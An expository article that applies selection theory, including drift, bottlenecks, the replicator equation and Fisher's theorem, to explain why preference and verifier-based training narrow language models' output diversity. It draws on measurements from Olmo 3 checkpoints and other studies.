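# Why training language models on a learned reward narrows their outputs: an account from selection theory

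## Preference training, selection theory and how variety is measured

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in making AI chat systems such as ChatGPT, in which developers take a language model that can already continue a text and train it to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The resulting models are easier to use, but their answers vary less. Someone who asks many times for a poem or a plan keeps getting similar ones. Biologists have long studied a comparable loss in populations, where variants that leave more offspring spread and the rest become rare. The mathematics of that process, selection theory, also covers variants that disappear by chance alone. Applying it to language models takes some preparation, partly because "variety" has several meanings, and the measures for them do not always rise and fall together.

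### Training on preferences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over complete answers to a given prompt.

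*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe for preference training, which goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate about 10,000 example answers. Without this step, a model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a list of similar questions. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons, which covered 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, to train a reward model, a second language model that scores any answer with a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce answers with higher scores.

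A comparison shows only which answer won, so turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Scores can take any value, so two answers that people find equally good will rarely get exactly the same score.

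During reinforcement learning the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too far can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually add a charge for moving away from the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from which reward training starts. The policy then maximises

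average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, in which 1/β determines how strongly a given difference in reward changes the relative probability of two answers.

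Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the logarithm of that probability ratio, and fits the policy itself to the recorded choices. The training loss falls whenever the ratio for the chosen answer rises relative to the ratio for the rejected one. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers from the policy as it changes.

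Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, starts with SFT on about a million examples, continues with preference training on about a million pairs and ends with a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Later recipes for reasoning models use far more compute for that last kind of training.

### Rewards from a verifier

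A verifier is a program that marks answers correct or incorrect, for example by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result or by running code against tests. Training on its verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a small group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with three correct answers, each correct one scores about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

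All correct answers in a group thus get the same score, however common or unusual they are. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state formally that the objective, the total probability of correct answers, reaches its maximum of 1 for any policy that gives only correct answers. A policy that always repeats one correct solution therefore scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions.

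Verifier studies are useful even to someone interested mainly in human preferences, because a verifier gives two correct answers exactly the same reward. If one displaces the other, a difference in reward cannot be the reason. Under a learned reward, an answer may become rare because the reward model scored it slightly lower, because it was already rare at the outset, or because it was missing by chance from the samples used for training, and the data are seldom enough to tell these causes apart.

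Lambert notes that some recipes add small rewards for format or penalties for length, so two correct answers can still receive different rewards. Many recipes for reasoning models also leave out the KL penalty. A verifier experiment can therefore show that a cause exists, but the size of its effect may be quite different in preference training.

### A population of three types

Suppose a population contains types A, B and C in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each type has a fitness, the rate at which it multiplies. Every A and every C leaves one offspring, and every B leaves two. The average is 1.3 offspring, and each type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by 1.3. The shares become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, and after five generations B holds 93% of the population. This is natural selection. Its general form is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion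 to its fitness minus the average fitness.

Selection needs variation, since there is nothing to select between if all members of a population are identical. It also tends to remove variation, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) describes it as a homogenising force. But selection can maintain variation when it is frequency-dependent, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it is. If rare types do better than common ones, selection keeps them all in the population.

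If the three types instead have equal fitness, and the next generation consists of ten offspring, each with a parent drawn at random, the chance that C leaves no offspring is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. Biologists use the term "drift" for such random changes in a type's share. Unlike selection, drift cannot consistently raise or lower a type's share, as the McCoy Lab's *Genetic drift* explains. It matters most for neutral differences, which the Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines as those with so little effect on fitness, or none, that drift rather than selection determines what happens to them.

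Once a type has vanished, neither drift nor selection can bring it back. When only one type remains, the population has reached fixation, and new variety must come from mutation, which creates types, or migration, which brings them in from another population. Coop's *Population and Quantitative Genetics* adds to these forces recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations. Where reshuffling is incomplete, a trait can spread without any advantage of its own because its gene sits near one that selection favours.

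When these terms are applied to a language model, the population is the set of possible answers to one prompt. A type is a mode, meaning a distinct kind of answer or solution rather than a rewording of one. Its share is the probability the policy assigns to it, and its fitness is some function of its reward. Each update of the model corresponds to a generation, and the few answers sampled for that update are like the ten offspring above. Answers from another source, such as a store of old solutions, would count as migrants.

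Extinction works a little differently in language models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a model normally gives every possible answer some positive probability, so no answer disappears outright. But many answers are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. If a model's chance of answering a prompt correctly is far below one in a thousand, a thousand attempts will usually all fail, and the correct answer is effectively unavailable for training or to a user.

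### Measuring variety

The shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can also represent three modes among a policy's correct answers. The surprise of drawing a mode with share p is −log p, and entropy is the average surprise of a draw. With natural logarithms, the entropy here is 1.03. Its exponential, 2.80, is the effective number of modes, so the policy is about as varied as one that chooses evenly among 2.8 modes. Three equal shares would give exactly 3.

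Pair diversity is the chance that two random draws differ in mode. Both draws fall on a mode of share p with probability p², so pair diversity is 1 − Σp², which here is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Geneticists call this quantity expected heterozygosity, because under random mating p² is also the fraction of offspring that inherit a variant of share p from both parents. In the population where B multiplied twice as fast, pair diversity falls only from 0.62 to 0.615 in the first generation, because B did not start out as the most common type. By the fifth generation it has fallen to 0.13.

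Two further measures count successes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, or 1 − (1 − P)^k if each sample is correct with probability P. Distinct@k is the expected number of different correct modes among k samples. Both look like measures of variety, but d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, warn that both also rise when a policy simply becomes more accurate. An invented case with eight samples shows how far this can mislead:

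| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample is correct | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Shares of the modes among correct answers | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Effective number of modes | 2.80 | 1.85 |
| Pair diversity | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Pass@8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Distinct@8 | 1.96 | 1.99 |

The correct answers have become much more alike, yet the number of different solutions in eight attempts has risen slightly. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore calculate pair diversity among correct answers only. On the first three levels of their benchmark, ModeBench, frontier models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with an average pair diversity of 0.23. Among models with fewer than two billion parameters, the most varied answered 27% correctly, with a pair diversity of 0.57.

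All of this assumes that someone can tell whether two answers share a mode. ModeBench uses tasks in which a program can decide, such as colouring a graph, where each valid colouring is a separate mode. No such program exists for essays and stories, so researchers use cruder measures. Some count distinct word sequences or measure how much short sequences overlap between answers. This takes little computation, but it counts two wordings of one idea as different. Others convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then measure the distances. Embeddings capture paraphrase better but can miss patterns that their training did not cover. A third option is to have another model judge which answers are equivalent, but that model's mistakes then affect the measurement.

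Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested their own diversity measure, which is based on how much easier an answer is to predict once a language model has read the others. On one part of McDiv, a collection of human-written responses labelled as high or low diversity, it classified 84.6% of the sets correctly. The best embedding measure classified 89.7% correctly, so even a good automatic measure misjudges a fair number of cases.

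Training software most often records token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, but this is a poor guide to how many different answers a policy gives. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics questions and compared token entropy with the entropy of the final answers, before and after verifier training. For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, or from roughly 3.7 effective answers to 1.9. For DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. A policy can be uncertain about many tokens and still reach the same answer. In the other models compared, both entropies fell.

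### What a fall in variety can mean

Answer entropy can fall without any loss of good solutions. When a problem has one right answer, a perfect policy would have an answer entropy of zero, and accuracy rose in both of those models, from 54.5% to 65.4% for ProRL and from 43.0% to 61.3% for DAPO-32B. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish three changes that lower the entropy of a policy's complete answers. Training may shift probability from wrong answers to right ones, or it may standardise the wording while preserving every method of solution. It may also concentrate the correct answers on fewer methods, which is the only one of the three changes that loses good solutions.

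Total entropy cannot distinguish the loss of wrong answers from the loss of a correct mode, as a small example shows. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong, spread evenly over four texts, and half are correct, spread evenly over two modes with four wordings each. The total entropy is 3.5 bits. It falls to 3 bits if the policy drops all the wrong answers, and also if it keeps them but loses one of the two correct modes. It falls further, to 2.5 bits, if the policy keeps the wrong answers and both modes but reduces each mode to a single wording. Pair diversity among the correct answers, counted by mode, stays at 0.5 in the first and third cases and drops to zero when a mode disappears.

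Answer entropy can also fall when a model settles on a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the entropy of final answers over 256 responses per question for two small Qwen models. Entropy fell after verifier training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained models often settled on an incorrect answer.

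Yu and colleagues also estimated the effective number of correct modes before and after training models of three and seven billion parameters with six verifier-based methods, excluding solutions with faulty reasoning. One method, GTPO, drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its two models kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of modes, so most of the uncertainty it removed must not have been about which correct mode to produce. The other methods kept between 89% and 99.9%, so every trained model with a usable estimate lost some of its effective number of modes. These figures come from a single training run per method and a single family of models. A judge model, audited against human labels, sorted the solutions into modes.

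The three events are easiest to separate in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness and wording hardly matters. In a poem or a piece of advice, few answers are plainly wrong, and the wording may be much of what the reader wants. Standardised wording is then a loss in itself, and measures that count only modes will not detect it.

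## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

Users noticed the narrowing before anyone measured it systematically. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post on an online forum, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the instruction-trained model kept replying, in almost the same words, that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the instruction-trained model strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request changed which number the instruction-trained model favoured, and that number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

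Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities before sampling, did not restore variety. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the stock reply at first, but soon broke down into nonsense. Training had therefore done more than sharpen the base model's probabilities by a constant factor, because a higher temperature would have reversed that.

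In the post, janus originally attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy is trained against a reward model. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. The company had said only that its method was "similar but slightly different" and used the same human feedback data. RLHF could also cause the collapse. As an example, janus cited an OpenAI summariser that was trained too hard against its reward model and wrote its summaries to one template, including the spelling mistakes. But the best-known example, from text-davinci-002, came from some other kind of training. Because that example was hand-picked and the model's training was secret, it could not show which stage was responsible.

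### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained their own models for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They first used SFT to teach LLaMA, a base model with seven billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and optimised the SFT model against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Their third method, best-of-16 sampling, leaves the SFT model unchanged, draws 16 summaries from it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

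The researchers drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured their variety in three ways. The first measure counted distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. The second was the average distance between the embeddings of two summaries of the same post. The third used a classifier to judge whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another, and a set with more contradictions counted as more varied. The RLHF model scored much lower than the SFT model on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

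Kirk and colleagues also took one summary from each of many posts and measured how varied that collection was. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, yet on the first two measures its summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's or more so. The reward model's preferences therefore cannot fully explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled each other, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

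The same pattern appeared in a second family of models, OPT, at several sizes. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, however, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that their measures, which suit short texts, were the reason, because instruction-following answers are long and RLHF makes them longer. Across four values of β from 0.01 to 1.0, the summaries became less varied as the KL penalty rose. This was unexpected, because a higher penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The study did not include the base model in its comparison, so it measured how much variety RLHF removed after SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed.

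Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a model, questioned many times as if it were many people, shows the differences between individuals that real people show. They tested five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference fine-tuning, though most of the others had received instruction training.

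In the first task, each simulated person named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. The diversity score measures how much more answers differ between two people than between one person's two attempts. There is no gap if everyone shares the same associations. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model came close. A regression estimated that the preference-tuned models scored 0.495 below their partners, a statistically significant difference but a small one compared with the gap between any model and people.

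The second task used answers to questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of each thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level, and preference tuning lowered the estimate by 0.079 on average. A pair of models based on Google's Gemma did not follow the general pattern in either task, at least at some temperatures. The researchers excluded some models that gave too many unusable answers, including the only base model, so this comparison again mostly concerns what happens after instruction training.

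### Olmo 3 stage by stage

To find the stage at which variety is lost, researchers need a model family whose developers have published every intermediate version, as Olmo 3's have. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3 through 13 seven-billion-parameter checkpoints, all descended from one base model.

The checkpoints form three lineages. Think models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples produced by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages with different data. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero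 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, news summaries, stories and questions about values. For Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

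| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, which resembles the effective number of modes but does not require sorting answers into modes. The score is the exponential of an entropy computed from the similarities between all 16 answers. It is 1 if the answers are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. On average, it fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. The final Think model scored 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so its 16 answers to each problem varied little.

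The 38-point loss in the Instruct row is measured against the base model, but Instruct SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, when it had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT, with data from more sources, raised that figure by 24 points to 62%. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check.

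DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct (37% of what remained) and 4 from Think (11%). The researchers attribute the difference to the starting points, since Think had little variety left. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between tasks. In Instruct, DPO removed 63 points on a code-reasoning task, 53 on news summaries and 2 on WildBench, but added 21 on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning then removed 37 points on GSM8K.

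Most of the RL-Zero models changed little in other ways too, so their high figure does not show that reward training is harmless. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, against 93% for the finished Think model. Judges preferred RL-Zero stories to the base model's about half the time. One exception is an RL-Zero model trained for longer on code, which solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, far more than the base model. Among correct programs, structural variety was 0.58, against 0.59 for the base model, while an embedding measure designed for code fell from 0.17 to 0.12. A reward can therefore improve a policy considerably with a fairly small loss of variety, at least on one benchmark.

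The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The base model's answers are somewhat more varied at 1.0, so using that setting for it would make the losses look larger. Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of the variety readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Whole-answer embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.14 with the ratings of form, too weakly to distinguish from chance. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, but the same limitation probably applies, so a 62% loss in embedding distance does not mean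 that readers would judge the answers 62% less varied.

Outputs can become more similar in content even as their wording becomes more varied. In story writing, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

The trend extends beyond Olmo. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. A model's repeated answers changed significantly on 22 of these measures, and on 17 of those 22 they became more alike.

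### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Some of this loss may be an improvement. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent drop has two harmless causes: training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and it produces longer answers that combine information the base model spreads over several attempts.

Lake and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the contested questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness at 2.21 out of 5 and the chat model's at 4.78. They then asked GPT-4 whether each chat answer covered everything in a corresponding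 base answer. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

The positions taken in the answers also changed. The base model usually said yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides, and did so consistently. In the terms that Lake and colleagues borrow from work on pluralism, the model lost distributional pluralism (variety across answers) and gained Overton pluralism (variety within one answer).

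The first part of this argument can be tested on tasks where a program can check the answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would stay the same. The table uses their figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

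| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
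| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval the objection is almost entirely right. The base model rarely wrote a working program there, and most of its variety consisted of different failures. On the other five tasks, more than half of the drop remains after errors are removed. The finished Think model shows a similar pattern, with 65% to 95% of the drop remaining on those tasks. Karouzos and colleagues give 38% for MBPP in their text, but their figures give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so the 38% is probably the part of the drop due to removing errors.

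Comparing distance among correct answers may understate the narrowing, because it can be measured only on problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. For the base model these are probably the easier problems, which may allow fewer different solutions, while the trained models' figure includes harder ones. The understatement may be greatest on HumanEval, where the base model solved so little.

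The second part of the argument, that long answers combine what several short ones contained, is harder to test. Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not explain the differences in variety, but their check compares tasks, averaged over all the models. It cannot show whether a model's answers to a given question become more alike because each now includes more points. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think lineage lost 78% of its embedding distance. Lake and colleagues found answers covering both sides of questions like these, so an unknown part of that loss may reflect fuller answers.

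Combining does not help someone who wants several stories, because one story cannot contain the alternatives to it. On the story task, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both finished lineages, meaning there were fewer kinds of story to choose from. A judge model still preferred individual stories from these lineages to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Effects of the prompt's format

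The variety of a model's outputs also depends on how the request is formatted. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Training data use the same markers, so a model may come to associate them with a narrow style of answer. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and others, *The price of format*, as evidence that chat templates themselves reduce variety.

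*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes repetitive answers as most likely when a prompt resembled the questions and instructions used in training. When janus presented the request for a random number as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly even spread of numbers, more even than davinci's. The same code was much less effective at producing an even spread when it appeared inside a chat.

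Examples in a prompt can narrow a base model's outputs without further training. Lake and colleagues placed three question-and-answer pairs before each question to the Llama 2 base model. On open-ended questions, the overlap in vocabulary between its answers rose from 0.11 to 0.24, about halfway to the chat model's 0.34, and the answers became more helpful. SFT may therefore reduce variety partly by showing the model which of its many styles is wanted.

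Karouzos and colleagues tested another aspect of format by preventing the Think models from writing out their reasoning. They conclude that this never restores variety and that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their results support this on most tasks, where embedding distance hardly changed or even fell. But on the three summarisation tasks, suppressing the reasoning roughly doubled the distance in the finished model, from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, and the share that a judge preferred to a human-written summary fell from 38% to 13%. Some of the regained variety probably came from bad summaries, but format still had a considerable effect on these tasks.

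### Demonstrations as a population bottleneck

During SFT the model only imitates examples and receives no reward, so a theory in which answers compete for a learned reward cannot explain the 62 points that Think lost at this stage. Instruct finished 66 points below the base model, and the theory could explain at most the 28 points it lost during DPO and reinforcement learning.

These proportions come from one family of models. Preference training can remove more variety from a model that starts it with more, as happened with Instruct. Reward may also have narrowed Think's outputs before preference training, through one of its two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, Think became narrower by learning to imitate them.

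SFT reduces variety through its training loss, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. If each prompt comes with one answer, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that answer a probability of 1. When a prompt comes with many answers, the model minimises the loss by reproducing them in the same proportions as the training data. Real models do not memorise millions of answers exactly, but they learn what the answers to similar prompts have in common.

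Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show how quickly one-sided examples take effect. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable solutions, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT to always choose the same side, in twelve separate runs for each model. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training data. DPO and RLHF had the same effect when every preference favoured the same side, so a one-sided signal narrows the answers whether or not it is a reward.

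SFT on varied examples can make outputs more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide, which is 1 minus pair diversity when answers are sorted into modes. Before training, three of the four models had a median collision probability between 1.6 and 2.9 times that of the respondents. After enough training, all four were close to the human level. The researchers repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, measuring similarity between programs instead of exact matches. Some models began less varied than people and others more varied, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

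Their theory explains why. If p is the distribution of the example answers and q the model's distribution, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most

√KL(p, q).

A divergence of 0.01 thus allows a gap of at most 0.1. The more closely a model matches its data, the less its variety can rise above or fall below theirs. SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs. Its effect depends on how varied the data are and how well the model has learned them.

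Biologists know a similar process as a bottleneck. When a few individuals found a new population, it begins with only the variants that they happened to carry, however varied the old population was. Suppose that N founders come at random from a population with pair diversity H, that each carries one type, and that all leave equal numbers of descendants. Two random members of the new population descend from the same founder with probability 1/N, in which case they have the same type. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the old population did. The expected pair diversity is therefore

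H × (1 − 1/N).

On average, a hundred founders preserve 99% of the pair diversity, ten preserve 90% and two preserve half. Some diversity is lost on average even when no variant is better than another.

In SFT, the sources of the example answers are most naturally seen as the founders of a population. Think had 2.3 million examples but only two teachers, and it lost most of its variety at once. Variety fell on all 15 tasks, including story writing and questions about values, which have little to do with reasoning data. When Instruct training added answers from several other models, variety rose again on most tasks, as migrants restore variation to an isolated population.

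The fit is loose in several respects. Think kept 38% of the base model's embedding distance, not far from the half that the formula gives for two founders, but the comparison means little because a teacher is not a single type. Each teacher can give many different answers. If two teachers supply equal numbers of examples, the average distance between two random answers is

(w + b) / 2,

where w is the average distance between answers from the same teacher and b the average distance between answers from different teachers. If the two teachers write alike, b is hardly larger than w, and the second adds almost nothing. Karouzos and colleagues suspect as much, since they describe the teachers as coming from related training lineages, but they measured neither quantity.

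Karouzos and colleagues also did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else constant. The data for Think and Instruct also differ in content, format and whether the answers include reasoning, and Instruct SFT began from a model that Think SFT had already narrowed. Retraining itself might explain some of the recovery. The paper leaves a direct test of the data's composition to future work. For such a test, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same prompts and the same number of answers, using one teacher for the first copy, two for the second and eight for the third.

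A biological bottleneck also loses variants by chance, whereas developers choose teachers for the quality of their answers, which is a form of selection even if SFT itself uses no reward. Variants that disappear from a model's ordinary answers may still survive in the model, whereas a founding population has no hidden store of the variants it lost. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one side of a dilemma became worse at arguing the other side, even when told to. Further training only on recognising which answer expressed which view restored much of that ability, though the models' usual answers stayed mostly one-sided.

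The two lineages also finished at nearly the same level, with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Instruct stayed more varied than Think only until DPO, which together with reinforcement learning removed its advantage. If the number of founders decided the outcome, that advantage should have lasted. A bottleneck may explain why Think narrowed so early, but explaining Instruct's later losses requires a force that keeps acting after the founders' variety has been passed on.

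## Reward optimisation written as natural selection

Each update in reward training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. For a single prompt, one idealised form of this training exactly follows the equations of natural selection in an asexual population, where every offspring has one parent and belongs to its parent's type. Commonly used methods follow those equations less closely.

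### One update as one generation

Number the possible outputs for a prompt 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let output i have probability p_i and reward r_i. An update should raise the average reward without moving the policy too far at once. One method, mirror ascent, chooses the new probabilities q_i that maximise

Σ q_i r_i − (1/η) × KL(q, p).

Here p is the policy just before the update and η is the step size. This KL term limits only how far the policy moves in a single update, because p changes with each update, unlike the fixed reference model in RLHF.

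Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the maximum lies where the objective has the same slope in every q_i. That condition gives log q_i = log p_i + ηr_i + a constant, and therefore

q_i = p_i × exp(ηr_i) / Z, where Z = Σ p_j × exp(ηr_j).

The update multiplies the probability of each output i by exp(ηr_i), where r_i is its reward, and divides by the total, Z. This is one generation of selection, in which exp(ηr_i) is the fitness of output i and Z is the average fitness. After T updates with fixed rewards, the multipliers combine into exp(ηTr_i), a form that *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) calls an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

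When η is small, exp(ηr_i) is close to 1 + ηr_i and Z is close to 1 + ηr̄, where r̄ is the mean reward. The change in p_i is then about ηp_i(r_i − r̄). If time t is η times the number of updates, the limit of ever smaller steps is

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄).

This is the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) applied it to a game model of RLHF, partly because the equation resembles gradient descent. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it from mirror ascent, which shows the kind of training that the equation describes exactly.

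### Improvement uses up variation

The mean reward is Σ p_i r_i, so under the replicator equation it changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ r_i p_i(r_i − r̄) = Var(r).

The mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated the biological version in 1930 as his fundamental theorem of natural selection. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model answers correctly with probability P, the variance is P(1 − P). The mean reward therefore rises fastest when half the answers are correct, and stops rising when all or none are.

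The mean cannot rise above the highest available reward, so the variance in reward must eventually shrink to zero, though it can grow before then. It changes at a rate equal to the average of (r_i − r̄)³, which is positive when a few rare outputs score far above the rest. A model can still produce varied outputs when the variance in reward is zero. If ten solutions earn the same reward, for example, the replicator equation leaves their relative shares unchanged.

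Fisher's theorem is a special case of the Price equation, which describes how the average of any quantity z changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here w is a type's fitness divided by the average fitness, and E denotes an average over the population. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive when types with high z also have high fitness. The second term covers changes in the types' own values of z. The length of a given text never changes, so this term is zero for length, and in the small-step limit the average length changes at the rate Cov(r, length). Replacing length with reward gives Fisher's theorem.

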